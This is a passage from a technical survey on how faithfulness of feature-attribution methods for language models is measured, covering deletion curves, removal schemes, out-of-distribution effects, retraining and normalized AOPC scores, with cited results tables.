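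Grad-ELLM's 0.919 also depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scores 2.398. A value above 1 means erasing part of the prompt changed the output more than erasing all of it, which suggests the all-zero input is a poor reference point for BoolQ. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls to fourth place on that model, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT.

Huang and Chan blame Grad-ELLM's dense scores for its weaker insertion results. Soft perturbation is less sensitive to small swaps in the ranking. If two words score 0.51 and 0.50, exchanging their scores changes each word's chance of being kept by only one percentage point, whereas in a ranked test it changes which word is removed first.

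Soft tests take a lot of computation, however. Huang and Chan average 15 random erasures at each of the 19 settings, so one metric at one output token takes 285 model runs, compared with 21 for a deletion curve with 20 blocks. For longer responses, they reduce the number of runs by testing only every fifth generated token.

### Step size and stopping early

The number of units removed at each step changes the score even when the replacement is the same. In the four-sentence example, cutting one sentence at a time gives 0.2625 for the order A, B, C, D and 0.725 for the reverse. Cutting two at a time gives the curves 1, 0.10, 0 and 1, 0.85, 0, with areas of 0.30 and 0.675. The larger steps move both scores toward 0.5, which makes good and bad attributions look more alike. Cutting all four sentences at once would give exactly 0.5 for any order.

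Removing one unit at a time gives the most detail but takes the most runs. Removing a fixed percentage at each step keeps the number of runs the same for every prompt, but the resolution then depends on the prompt's length. A 5% step removes one token from a 20-token question and 50 tokens from a 1,000-token document. A dataset average over prompts of very different lengths therefore mixes fine tests with coarse ones.

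Lan and colleagues block 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the tokens in passages from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, and measure the area over that range only. The passages average 169 tokens, so 1% is about two tokens and 20% is about 34. Stopping at 20% takes fewer runs and keeps the altered prompts closer to ordinary ones. It also makes the score depend entirely on the top of the ranking.

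Stopping the test early can favor some methods over others. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares three attribution methods on image classifiers by pixel flipping. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier's score falls by far the most steeply at first and then levels off, so a test that stopped early would rate the method higher than one that ran to the end.

Lan and colleagues partly make up for the missing range by running the test in both directions. Their score, *symmetric relevance gain*, is the area for removing the lowest-ranked tokens first minus the area for removing the highest-ranked first. It comes from Blücher and colleagues' 2024 paper on pixel flipping. If the test removed every token, the gain would equal the insertion area minus the deletion area, because the insertion area equals the area for deletion in reverse order. With a stop at 20%, the lowest-first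 curve instead measures how harmless it is to remove the bottom fifth of the ranking.

The second direction reverses the ranking of two methods in the reported results. After each removal, the model writes a new response, and its overlap with the original response is measured.

| Average overlap with the original response | AtMan | Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked tokens removed first (lower is better) | 0.783 | 0.823 |
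| Lowest-ranked tokens removed first (higher is better) | 0.838 | 0.906 |
| Symmetric relevance gain (higher is better) | 0.055 | 0.082 |

AtMan finds important tokens by altering the model's attention, while Attention Rollout multiplies attention weights across layers. AtMan scores better if the evaluator removes only the top-ranked tokens, but Attention Rollout scores better once the score also counts the bottom-ranked ones. The same reversal occurs with all five of the paper's output measures, although the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap on this measure.

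### How far rankings move

No published study seems to have scored language-model attributions with RISE or MAS under several of the simple schemes and compared the rankings. Related measurements on text suggest the differences would be substantial.

*ICE* reports that switching the removal rule changed faithfulness by as much as 44 percentage points, though typical gaps are presumably smaller. With deletion, 18 of its 56 English configurations were "anti-faithful", meaning they did worse than a randomized baseline. Some of those attributions may be poor, but testing with only one removal rule cannot distinguish a poor attribution from an unsuitable way of removing text. *ICE* also reports preliminary evidence that faithfulness still depends on the removal rule when the units are whole reasoning steps.

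Zhao and Aletras found that two of five attribution methods swapped ranks when removal was soft instead of hard. Soft-NC distinguished DeepLIFT from random scores more often than it did the other four methods (0.561), but DeepLIFT ranked second from last under the hard version (0.372). Integrated Gradients ranked first under the hard version and second from last under Soft-NC. The Soft-NC results for the five methods all lie between 0.514 and 0.561, so their order may not be very stable.

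Huang and Chan's experiments include a more controlled comparison, which keeps the attributions and the rule for erasing words the same but changes how attention is handled. In their main tests, the model recomputes its attention for each altered prompt, so it can attend to other words when one is erased. In a second set, they reuse the attention pattern from the original prompt, so attention can't shift. On π-Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM ranked first on both models when attention was recomputed. With attention fixed, it stayed first on one model and fell to seventh of nine on the other.

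The two versions measure different things, so neither is simply the correct one. If a prompt states a fact twice, fixed attention comes closer to measuring which copy the model used, while adaptive attention, which deletion curves normally use, measures whether the model could have done without that copy.

Image studies have examined the choice of replacement more directly. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) scored the original RISE attribution method and a modified version, RISE+, under standard deletion and a variant, Deletion+, where lower scores are better. With the ResNet50 classifier, switching to Deletion+ lowered the score of RISE from 0.411 to 0.256 and that of RISE+ from 0.354 to 0.192. RISE+ scored better under both, but its advantage grew from about 14% to 25%. With a second classifier, VGG16, it grew from about 7% to 16%. If one paper reported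 only the Deletion+ score for RISE (0.256) and another only the standard deletion score for RISE+ (0.354), a reader comparing them would wrongly conclude that RISE was better.

*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of coloring over parts of an image. Filling each part with its own average color hid less from the classifier than using any single color everywhere. It hid even less when the parts were smaller, because a small patch is often nearly uniform, so its average resembles the original. A method of removing text could fail in the same way if the substitute resembles the token it replaces.

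In images, changing the replacement sometimes changes the ranking itself. In Walker and colleagues' baseline test, RISE rankings under different replacements often agreed only weakly.

### Checking a result under several schemes

A robustness check should change only the removal scheme, keeping the attribution, the response, the response score, the eligible tokens and the blocks fixed. The schemes should also differ in what they leave in place of the removed text. Padding and end-of-sequence tokens both keep positions and insert a foreign symbol, so agreement between them is weak evidence of robustness. A better set is cutting, which shifts positions and leaves no gap; attention blocking, which keeps positions and inserts nothing; and one substitute token, which keeps positions and inserts a symbol.

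For each scheme, the evaluator should report the response scores for the full and emptied prompts before rescaling, since the emptied prompt's score alone can reverse a MAS comparison. The evaluator should also test a random removal order under each scheme. If random removal with padding makes the response score collapse within two steps, a steep curve under that scheme is weak evidence that the attribution is faithful.

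The most useful result is then the ranking of the methods under each scheme, along with the number of prompts on which each method scores best. Averaging the scores across schemes would hide a reversal and give more weight to whichever scheme spreads the methods furthest apart. If one method ranks first under cutting and another under blocking, the evaluator should report that the comparison is unresolved. Repeating one scheme with a different step size also helps, as does scoring a few prompts twice without changing them. Shilpika and colleagues note that graphics processors can return slightly different log-probabilities for the same input. Differences between methods should be clearly larger than this variation.

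A modest comparison takes a manageable amount of compute. Testing eight attribution methods and one random order, with 20 blocks and three schemes, takes 517 runs per prompt. The schemes share one run on the full prompt, but each needs its own run on the emptied prompt. If this is too much compute for a whole dataset, an evaluator could check a random sample of prompts, chosen before seeing any scores.

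## Telling lost evidence from unnatural input

Deleting part of the prompt can lower the response score both by removing evidence and by garbling the prompt, and RISE and MAS measure only the total drop. Researchers call the second effect the out-of-distribution problem because the altered prompt is unlike the model's training data.

### The objection

The objection is that a fall in the response score may reflect the strangeness of the altered prompt rather than the loss of evidence. It depends on two premises. The first is that altered prompts are unlike training text, which is truer of replacing half the words with padding than of cutting one whole sentence. The second is that models may behave differently than usual on such text, because training adjusts their predictions on text like the training data, and their predictions on anything else are a side effect.

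Hooker and colleagues made this objection in 2019. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry but think it needs a stronger argument. For a single trained model, they say, the cause of a fall is clear: replacing part of the input changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have predicted something else, but it would be a different model.

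They themselves argue that the score no longer means what people think it means. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the prediction may depend more on accidents such as the random numbers that initialized the model. Suppose a developer trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each label by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's prediction for a lone mask token. That input never appeared in the training examples, so they didn't determine the prediction.

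This version of the objection applies directly to deletion curves. A curve always shows a real effect on this model of removing text from the prompt, but that effect may not reliably indicate how the model used the text when the prompt was intact.

Hase and colleagues also measured the effect of the removal scheme by itself. They removed the same randomly chosen tokens under five schemes and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Since every scheme removed the same tokens, lost evidence can't explain a difference between two schemes that don't fill in other words. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with zeroed embeddings than with mask tokens. RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate when they cut the tokens out than when they blocked attention to them.

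### Why next-token models may be worse affected

Mask-trained models such as BERT and RoBERTa are trained on text with missing tokens, and they can use the words on both sides of a gap. But their tolerance for masking is limited. Madsen and colleagues point out that these models usually train with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, whereas a deletion test masks up to 100%, and that a model may lose what it learned about the mask token when it is fine-tuned for a task.

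A model trained only to predict the next token has usually had no such practice. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual altered text is for one such model, an instruction-following version of Gemma-2b. They computed the model's negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable text, on 200 SST-2 sentences and set a threshold at the 99th percentile. They then altered the top-ranked 10% to 50% of the tokens and counted how many altered sentences exceeded the threshold.

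| Treatment of the top-ranked tokens | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Attention blocking | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Rewriting by another model (Pythia-2.8B) | 2.6% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Each column is an attribution method. Gradient norm uses the size of the gradient at each token, erasure zeroes out one token at a time, and KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the effects of many random alterations.

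The result for attention blocking is surprising because the scheme otherwise seems unintrusive. But the measure may exaggerate the problem. Hiding earlier words makes later ones harder to predict even if the model handles the gap well, so improbable text does not always mean that the model's behavior is unrepresentative. The experiment also included no model trained with masking, so it doesn't directly test whether next-token models are worse affected.

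The figures were very different for a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the sentiment task, where no treatment in the table produced more than 2.3% improbable sentences. With mask tokens, the share was between 0.0% and 0.5%, below the 1% of unaltered sentences that exceed the threshold by construction. Since a sentence full of mask tokens is surely not more ordinary than a real one, the fine-tuned model's probabilities have probably stopped distinguishing ordinary text from damaged text. This fits earlier research, cited by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, on how fine-tuning erases general knowledge of language.

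### The reply that every method faces the same disturbance

Unnatural input can affect a comparison of attribution methods even when the evaluator applies the same removal scheme to all of them. If garbling lowered every curve equally at every step, the best method would still come first. But the amount of garbling depends on which words are missing, and that differs from one ranking to another.

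In the earlier example, the input is "The trial did not meet its main goal" and the response is that the trial failed. Neither "main" nor "did" provides much of the evidence, so an attribution that ranks either word first is wrong. Deleting "main" leaves an ordinary sentence. Deleting "did" leaves "The trial not meet its main goal", and the broken grammar may lower the response score. If it does, an attribution that ranks "did" first gets a better deletion score than one that ranks "main" first, even though both are equally wrong.

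The table's figures for cutting suggest that such differences can be large. With the same removal rule, sentences and number of tokens, the share of improbable sentences was four times as high for KernelSHAP as for gradient norm. KernelSHAP also did little better than random selection on these sentences in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's faithfulness test. It may have tended to pick words that hold a sentence together, and the damage from removing them could raise its score on an ordinary deletion test.

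Attribution methods that work by removing words also have an advantage in deletion tests. Leave-one-out attribution gives a high score to any word whose removal breaks the sentence, whether or not the word carries evidence. A deletion test that removes words the same way then appears to confirm the score.

Results from Hase and colleagues suggest that unnatural input can change which attribution method scores better. They compared Anchors and LIME on SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, using sufficiency, for which lower is better. Anchors scored better on ordinary BERT classifiers (11.9 against 20.0), but LIME scored better on classifiers they had trained to handle missing words (27.1 against 31.0). Hase and colleagues recomputed the attributions for the new classifiers, so the reversal could also come from changes in what the models relied on.

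### Retraining on altered data

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain) as a remedy in 2019. The evaluator goes through the whole dataset and removes the features that an attribution method ranks highest, then trains a new model on what is left and measures its performance. This model has been trained on inputs with gaps, so a loss of performance should reflect missing information.

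ROAR takes a lot of compute because each attribution method needs a separate training run at each level of removal. Comparing eight methods at 20 levels would take 160 runs, whereas a deletion test needs only forward passes through an existing model. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset and cannot assess the attribution for one prompt.

Madsen and colleagues also object that the evaluator ends up measuring a different model from the one of interest, and that the altered data can leak the correct label. The leak presumably arises because the attributions depend on the label, so the positions of the gaps can reveal it. Redundant data can also make a correct attribution look wrong. If every review contains two clues and the original model used only one, the retrained model can learn to use the other. In 2022, Madsen and a different group of coauthors addressed this problem with a recursive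 version of ROAR, which recomputes the attributions after each round of removal.

### Training the model to accept gaps

It takes less compute to train one model, once, to handle any pattern of missing tokens. Madsen and colleagues do this with *masked fine-tuning*. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each example in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. The evaluator can then run an ordinary deletion test on the finished model.

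They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of performance on intact text, although training took roughly twice as many epochs. A fully masked text reveals only its length, so a model that handles masks properly should still do as well as always guessing the most common label. RoBERTa met that standard only with masked fine-tuning. They also used a statistical test, MaSF, which compares the model's internal activations on a masked input with those on randomly masked validation data. Inputs passed consistently only with masked fine-tuning. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but a pass does not prove that an input is familiar.

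The choice between the two remedies can affect the conclusions. Madsen and colleagues measure how far an attribution's curve lies below the curve for random masking. They express this gap as a percentage of the gap that would result if the first masking step already reduced performance to the fully masked level. On bAbI-2, a synthetic question-answering task, a gradient method scored 57.8% and Integrated Gradients scored 42.0% under recursive ROAR. With the mask-tolerant model, their scores were nearly equal, at 96.3% and 98.3%. Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect because the two procedures test different models.

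Hase and colleagues use a similar technique, which they call Counterfactual Training. For each training example, they add a copy that keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on text with missing tokens. The differences between removal schemes almost disappeared, as one would expect if unfamiliar input had caused them.

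Training on gaps also made high comprehensiveness scores harder to reach. On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of tokens for each text and kept the one with the best comprehensiveness. These best scores averaged 55.8 for ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for those trained on gaps. They suggest that it's easier to find token sets that push a model's confidence to an extreme when the resulting input is unfamiliar.

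Both techniques change the model. That is fine if the developer deploys the mask-tolerant version, as Madsen and colleagues intend. It is less useful for finding out which words a released Llama or Qwen model relied on, because a fine-tuned copy may rely on other words.

Both experiments also used classifiers trained on masked inputs. Madsen and colleagues expect next-token models to be harder to adapt, and suggest masking random input tokens during training while keeping the usual objective. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a next-token model to tolerate missing tokens in 2021, but in *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) regard this as impractical for large models. Madsen and colleagues also suggest telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that the text may contain redactions. This requires no fine-tuning, but an evaluator would still need to check that the model then treats the gaps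 as ordinary input.

### Filling the gaps with a second model

The evaluator can instead leave the tested model unchanged and make the altered prompt read naturally. The attribution method ReAGent replaces a random 30% of the tokens with RoBERTa's predictions for those positions and measures the change in the probability of the next token. Zhao and Shan use these replacements to compute attributions, not to evaluate them, but a deletion test could fill its gaps the same way.

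However, RoBERTa predicts a missing word from its context, which may imply the fact that the evaluator deleted. For example, an item adapted from LongRA, a dataset in Zhao and Shan's experiments, has the prompt "When my flight landed in Japan, I changed my euros into yen. I was staying in the capital," and the response "Tokyo". Suppose that "Japan", "yen", "flight" and "euros" are removable, that the last two make no difference, and that the response scores are as follows.

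| Words removed | Score with gaps | Score with RoBERTa's words |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Japan" | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| "yen" | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| "Japan" and "yen" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| all four | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When removed words are left as gaps, an attribution that ranks "Japan" first and "yen" second has the rescaled curve 1, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 and a RISE deletion score of 0.1875. Swapping the two words gives 1, 0.95, 0, 0, 0 and a worse score of 0.3625. When RoBERTa fills the gaps, both attributions have the curve 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and score 0.375. RoBERTa restores each word from the other, so the first removal has no effect in either case.

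The score of 0.30 shows that the tested model made little use of "yen" without "Japan". RoBERTa inferred "Japan" from "yen", so the result now depends on what RoBERTa has learned about currencies. The opposite error is also possible. In the actual LongRA prompt, the wording is only "I converted my currency", which fits almost any country. RoBERTa might fill in "France", which would make "Tokyo" improbable because the prompt would now point to Paris.

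Shilpika and colleagues' attribution method averages over many possible fills, which makes the result depend less on a single word. Hase and colleagues included averaging among their five schemes, and it was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best one. They take low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, but this seems doubtful here, because a fluent fill can also lower accuracy by stating something new, as "France" does. Averaging was also too slow for them to use in Counterfactual Training.

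Zhao and Shan's comparison of replacement rules is similarly ambiguous. ReAGent stops when it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest attributions and the target word is still among the model's three most likely predictions. Depending on the model, this took an average of 108 to 364 steps with replacements predicted by RoBERTa and 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. RoBERTa's replacements may have made the prompts more natural, or they may have restored clues that random words destroyed. In either case, they would become less reliable late in a deletion test, because RoBERTa would have to predict most of the prompt from a few remaining words.

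### Generating text that supports a different answer

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replace deleted tokens with text meant to support a different answer, which avoids restoring the deleted fact. They first train an *editor*, a language model that receives a partly masked sentence and a label such as "positive" and learns to write the complete sentence. In the test, they mask the 10% of a sentence's tokens that the attribution method ranks highest and give the editor the classifier's second-choice label. If the rewritten sentence does not change the classifier's answer, they mask another 10%, stopping at 50%. The most faithful attribution method needs the least masking on average.

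The rewritten sentences were mostly ordinary text for the instruction-following Gemma. The share above the threshold was at most 2.6% with the two Pythia editors, but reached 10.9% with GPT-J-6B. The rankings of attribution methods were also fairly consistent across editors, with average correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 between any two of them. The correlations between an editor and a simple scheme such as cutting or masking were only 0.48 to 0.57. This is good evidence that the replacement rule affects the ranking, but weaker evidence that the editors' rankings are right, because all three editors were trained on the same kind of examples and may share biases.

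A test that uses natural sentences can still be insensitive. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, no attribution method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-following model.

The editor's freedom to choose replacement words is also a weakness. If an attribution ranks "surprisingly" first in "The film was surprisingly good", the editor can replace it with "not" and immediately reverse the label. The attribution then gets full credit for a word that may have had no influence on the original answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts.

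They also warn that generation takes a lot of computation for long texts, and tested the method only on classification. Adapting it to RISE or MAS would be difficult because a free-form response has no second-choice label. The evaluator would have to choose an alternative response, and the score could depend on that choice.

### Realistic fills without new evidence: FUD

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, add an explicit rule against restoring evidence. Their method, FUD, is for images. It keeps the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, replaces the rest with noise, and uses a diffusion model to turn the noise into a plausible picture in small steps. After each step, it copies the kept pixels back exactly. The remaining pixels follow the direction

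$$\nabla_x \log P(x)-\nabla_x \log P(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the unfinished image and $y$ is the class the classifier originally predicted. The first term makes the image more realistic. Subtracting the second steers the fill away from anything that would support class $y$. FUD applies this subtraction only in the last 5% of the steps, because the classifier's gradients are unreliable while the image is still mostly noise.

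Zhu and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. They measured realism by how well a detector could separate altered images from real ones. A score of 0.5 means the detector was guessing, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. With the ResNet-50 classifier, the detector scored 0.897 on images from standard insertion and deletion and 0.686 on images from FUD. ROAD, an earlier protocol that doesn't use a diffusion model, already lowered the score to 0.712.

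The ranking of the methods changed substantially under FUD. Iterative Search Attribution, which had the best insertion score of the 11, came tenth, and a boundary-based version of Integrated Gradients rose from fifth to first. There is no independent evidence of which ranking is correct.

Zhu and colleagues argue that FUD is more reliable partly because the classifier's confidence falls more steadily. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, a measure of steadiness (1 if confidence falls at every step) rose from 0.22 to 0.69. But FUD's design may cause some of this increase. FUD steers every filled region away from the original class, and the filled area grows at each step, so confidence should tend to fall whichever pixels it keeps. The subtraction also resembles an adversarial attack, which changes an image to mislead a classifier. FUD runs only in the direction that keeps important pixels,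 because keeping only unimportant ones would amplify such effects.

With 100 diffusion steps, FUD takes about four seconds per image and attribution, whereas blanking out pixels is almost instant. An evaluator could adapt FUD's rule to text by generating several fills for each gap and rejecting any that make the response more probable than the gap alone does. But if the rule rejects too many fills, only those that contradict the response will remain.

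### Checks an evaluator can run

Removing random units is a simple way to measure how disruptive a scheme is. Hase and colleagues used it to compare schemes, and Madsen and colleagues use random masking as the baseline for their faithfulness test. The random units should match those selected using the attribution in number and, ideally, in length.

Suppose that all the evidence for a response is in one of 20 sentences and the evaluator removes two at random. The chance of removing the evidence is 10%, so its loss should lower the rescaled response score by at most 0.10 on average. If the average fall is 0.40, most of it has another cause. This check tests the removal scheme in general, so it can miss a particular ranking that garbles the text more than random removal does.

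An evaluator can catch that by measuring how improbable each method's altered prompts are, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did, and reporting the share above a threshold beside the method's score. Their threshold depended on the two or three least probable of 200 sentences, so a larger sample would be safer. When a scheme shortens the prompt, the evaluator should use the average improbability per token, because having fewer tokens lowers the total. Unnatural text can also have low values, since a long run of identical padding tokens can be very predictable. An evaluator with access to the model's activations can use MaSF instead, but its published support on text comes from RoBERTa classifiers.

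Control sentences would give a more direct estimate of the effect of unnatural input. This is a proposal, although LongRA contains something similar. Each LongRA prompt includes an irrelevant distractor sentence, and Zhao and Shan keep only prompts for which the model predicts the same word with and without it. They use the distractors to check whether attributions wrongly highlight irrelevant text, not to measure the effect of unnatural input.

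To separate the two effects, the evaluator would add an irrelevant sentence to the prompt and remove it in two ways. The first is to cut the whole sentence, which leaves natural text, so the response score should barely change if the sentence is irrelevant. The second is to remove it with the scheme under test. Suppose the response score is 0.80 with the added sentence, 0.79 after cutting it and 0.60 after replacing its tokens with padding, and that the fully emptied prompt scores 0.30. Padding has lowered the score by an extra 0.19, or 38% of the curve's range, without removing any evidence. Subtracting this amount from the attribution's curve would be unsafe, because padding next to the real evidence may do more or less damage than padding elsewhere. But a gap that large is a good reason to choose a different scheme.

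## Comparing scores across methods, models and inputs

A RISE deletion score of 0.30 can be very good on one prompt and worse than chance on another, because the best possible score, the worst possible score and the score of a random ranking all depend on how the model combines the evidence in the prompt. Comparing attribution methods on the same model and prompts avoids most of this problem. But some methods resemble the test used to score them, and scores vary so much between prompts that a difference in averages can be hard to interpret.

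### What 0.30 means for four small models

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use four toy models to show how much the attainable scores vary. Each has four input units, which are either present (1) or removed (0):

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4,$$

$$f_3=0.7(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3(x_3\lor x_4),\qquad f_4=0.7(x_1\land x_2)+0.3(x_3\land x_4).$$

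The symbol $\lor$ means that either unit is enough, and $\land$ means that the model needs both. Edin and colleagues give the highest and lowest AOPC for each model. The table shows these converted to RISE deletion scores (lower is better), along with the average over all 24 possible orders.

| Model | Best order | Average random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, spread over four units | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
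| $f_2$, mostly one unit | 0.225 | 0.500 | 0.775 |
| $f_3$, either unit of a pair | 0.525 | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| $f_4$, both units of a pair | 0.200 | 0.292 | 0.475 |

In $f_1$ and $f_2$, each unit's true contribution is its coefficient. An attribution that reports the coefficients exactly scores 0.375 on $f_1$ and 0.225 on $f_2$. The second score is better only because $f_2$ relies on fewer units.

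No ranking can reach 0.30 on $f_1$ or $f_3$. On $f_2$, the order $x_3, x_1, x_4, x_2$ scores 0.30, far better than random, even though it puts the useless unit $x_1$ second. On $f_4$, any order that begins with $x_3, x_1$ also scores 0.30, slightly worse than random. Rescaling the curves cannot remove these differences, because all four models already output 1 with everything present and 0 with everything removed.

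In long prompts, where most units are irrelevant, the best and worst possible scores approach 0 and 1 for every model. The average score for a random order still depends on how the model uses the relevant units. If a response depends on two facts among 100 units, the random average is about 0.33 when the model needs both facts and about 0.67 when either is enough. If the model needs three facts together, the random average is about 0.25, so a score of 0.30 would be worse than chance.

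### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose placing each score between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order could get for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}}{\text{AOPC}_{\uparrow}-\text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}}.$$

For comprehensiveness, the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1. A RISE deletion score can be put on the same scale by subtracting it from the worst score and dividing the result by the worst score minus the best. The score of 0.30 then becomes 0.86 on $f_2$ and 0.64 on $f_4$.

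This also cancels the effect of the emptied prompt's score, as long as the evaluator doesn't clip the curve. In the earlier four-sentence example, switching from cutting to padding worsened the RISE score only because it changed this zero point. The best and worst scores would shift in the same way, so the normalized score would stay the same.

The exact version tries all $N!$ orders of $N$ units. Twelve units have about 479 million orders but produce only 4,096 distinct altered prompts. An evaluator can therefore score each prompt once, store the results, and use dynamic programming to build the best order from the best orders of smaller sets. Finding the exact limits for a test with ten sentences this way takes 1,024 model runs.

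The approximate version uses beam search, which builds an order one unit at a time. At each step, it extends each kept order with every remaining unit, scores the resulting prompts, and keeps the $B$ orders with the best totals so far. A second search keeps the worst totals. Together they take about $BN^2$ model runs, or 2,000 for 20 units and a beam of five. For BERT, which has 110 million parameters, the approximation took about a minute on a 100-unit text and ten minutes on a 512-unit text. Edin and colleagues say the time grows in proportion to model size, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need over an hour for the 100-unit text. The units also have to be the same for every method, because cutting blocks from each method's own ranking gives each method different limits.

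A beam of five was enough on four of the five datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words there matter only when the evaluator removes several together. If a text contains the same evidence twice, for example, deleting the first copy may seem to have no more effect than deleting an irrelevant word, so a narrow beam may drop that order before it reaches the second copy. The search would then underestimate the best possible score and make every method look closer to it. To guard against this, Edin and colleagues double the beam until two doublings in a row barely change the limits.

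They applied the method to 12 models and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier. The rescaling in RISE would remove part of this difference.

Normalization changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods. Edin and colleagues measured this with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For models ranked by comprehensiveness, the correlation between raw and normalized rankings was 0.71 to 0.93 on four datasets and only 0.25 on AG-News. For methods ranked on a single model, it was 0.81 to 0.99. Normalization cannot reorder the methods on a single prompt, because it applies the same subtraction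 and division to every score. It can change the order of their averages only by giving some prompts more weight than others.

Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalization for comparing models or judging a single score by itself, but not for ranking methods on one model. They also list eleven published studies that compare raw AOPC across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues, and say that those studies' conclusions may need re-evaluation.

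A normalized score still has no fixed chance level. A random order averages 0.50 on $f_1$ and $f_2$, 0.33 on $f_3$ and 0.67 on $f_4$, so the score of 0.64 on $f_4$ is below chance, even though it looks good. In one of Edin and colleagues' own comparisons, on Yelp, DecompX, a method that traces each token's contribution through the whole network, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier. They suggest that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' assumptions less well. But the two models could also have different chance levels, and the eight methods compared did not include a random ranking that would show this.

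An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by measuring from the random average instead of the worst order. The normalized score is then $(\text{random average} - \text{actual score}) / (\text{random average} - \text{best score})$, which is 0.73 for the ranking on $f_2$ and −0.09 for the one on $f_4$.

### Attributions that resemble the test

An attribution method can score well on a test because both perform the same calculation. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove an extreme case. One existing metric removes each word alone and correlates the changes in the prediction with the attribution scores. Occlusion, their name for leave-one-out attribution, uses those same changes as its attribution scores. It therefore gets a perfect 1.000 whether or not it is faithful, while the next-best method, LIME, gets 0.527.

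RISE is less circular because it removes words cumulatively. In Zhou and Shah's experiments, occlusion and the comprehensiveness test both delete words, yet occlusion scores 0.509 and Integrated Gradients, which never deletes a word, scores 0.525 (higher is better). Sharing a replacement token with the test may help a method, but it doesn't guarantee a good score. Edin and colleagues used the same token in the test and in five of their eight methods, but DecompX, which needs no replacement, did best in their Yelp comparison.

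Liang and colleagues build DeltaTrace's reference prompt by putting the end-of-sequence token at every eligible position, which is also how the deletion test empties the prompt. DeltaTrace and the test also use the same summed log-probability. DeltaTrace's scores therefore add up to the full height of the deletion curve before rescaling.

Their results also include Perturbation, a simple method that masks tokens separately and measures each effect. On VT-H2-C3, a task that requires following variable assignments through three parallel chains, Perturbation has a RISE score of 0.3844 and DeltaTrace has 0.1003. Separate masking did poorly on this task, but this may not be another case in which sharing the test's replacement did not help, because Liang and colleagues do not state which token Perturbation uses. Perturbation may also have explained only the answer, as it did in Pan and colleagues'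 comparison, while the test scored the whole response. The result therefore cannot show how much DeltaTrace gains from sharing the end-of-sequence token.

A direct check would be to compute DeltaTrace's attributions twice, once with the end-of-sequence token and once with another replacement, and run the deletion test on each version with both replacements. If each version did best when the test used its own replacement, part of DeltaTrace's advantage would come from using the same replacement as the test.

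### Searching for the best score

RISE depends only on the order of the units, so a developer can search for the order with the best score and present it as an attribution. Zhou and Shah did this with a beam search that maximized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Edin and colleagues later used the same kind of search to find their limits.

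They also tested whether the attribution recovers planted evidence. They gave the reviews random labels, added a sentence that revealed the label, such as "Not worth the money!", at the start or end, and trained a model on the altered data. The model could predict the labels only from the planted sentences. One version planted sentences in reviews with either label, and the other only in reviews labeled positive. They measured precision, the share of planted words that the attribution ranks at the top.

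| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Precision, both labels | Precision, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
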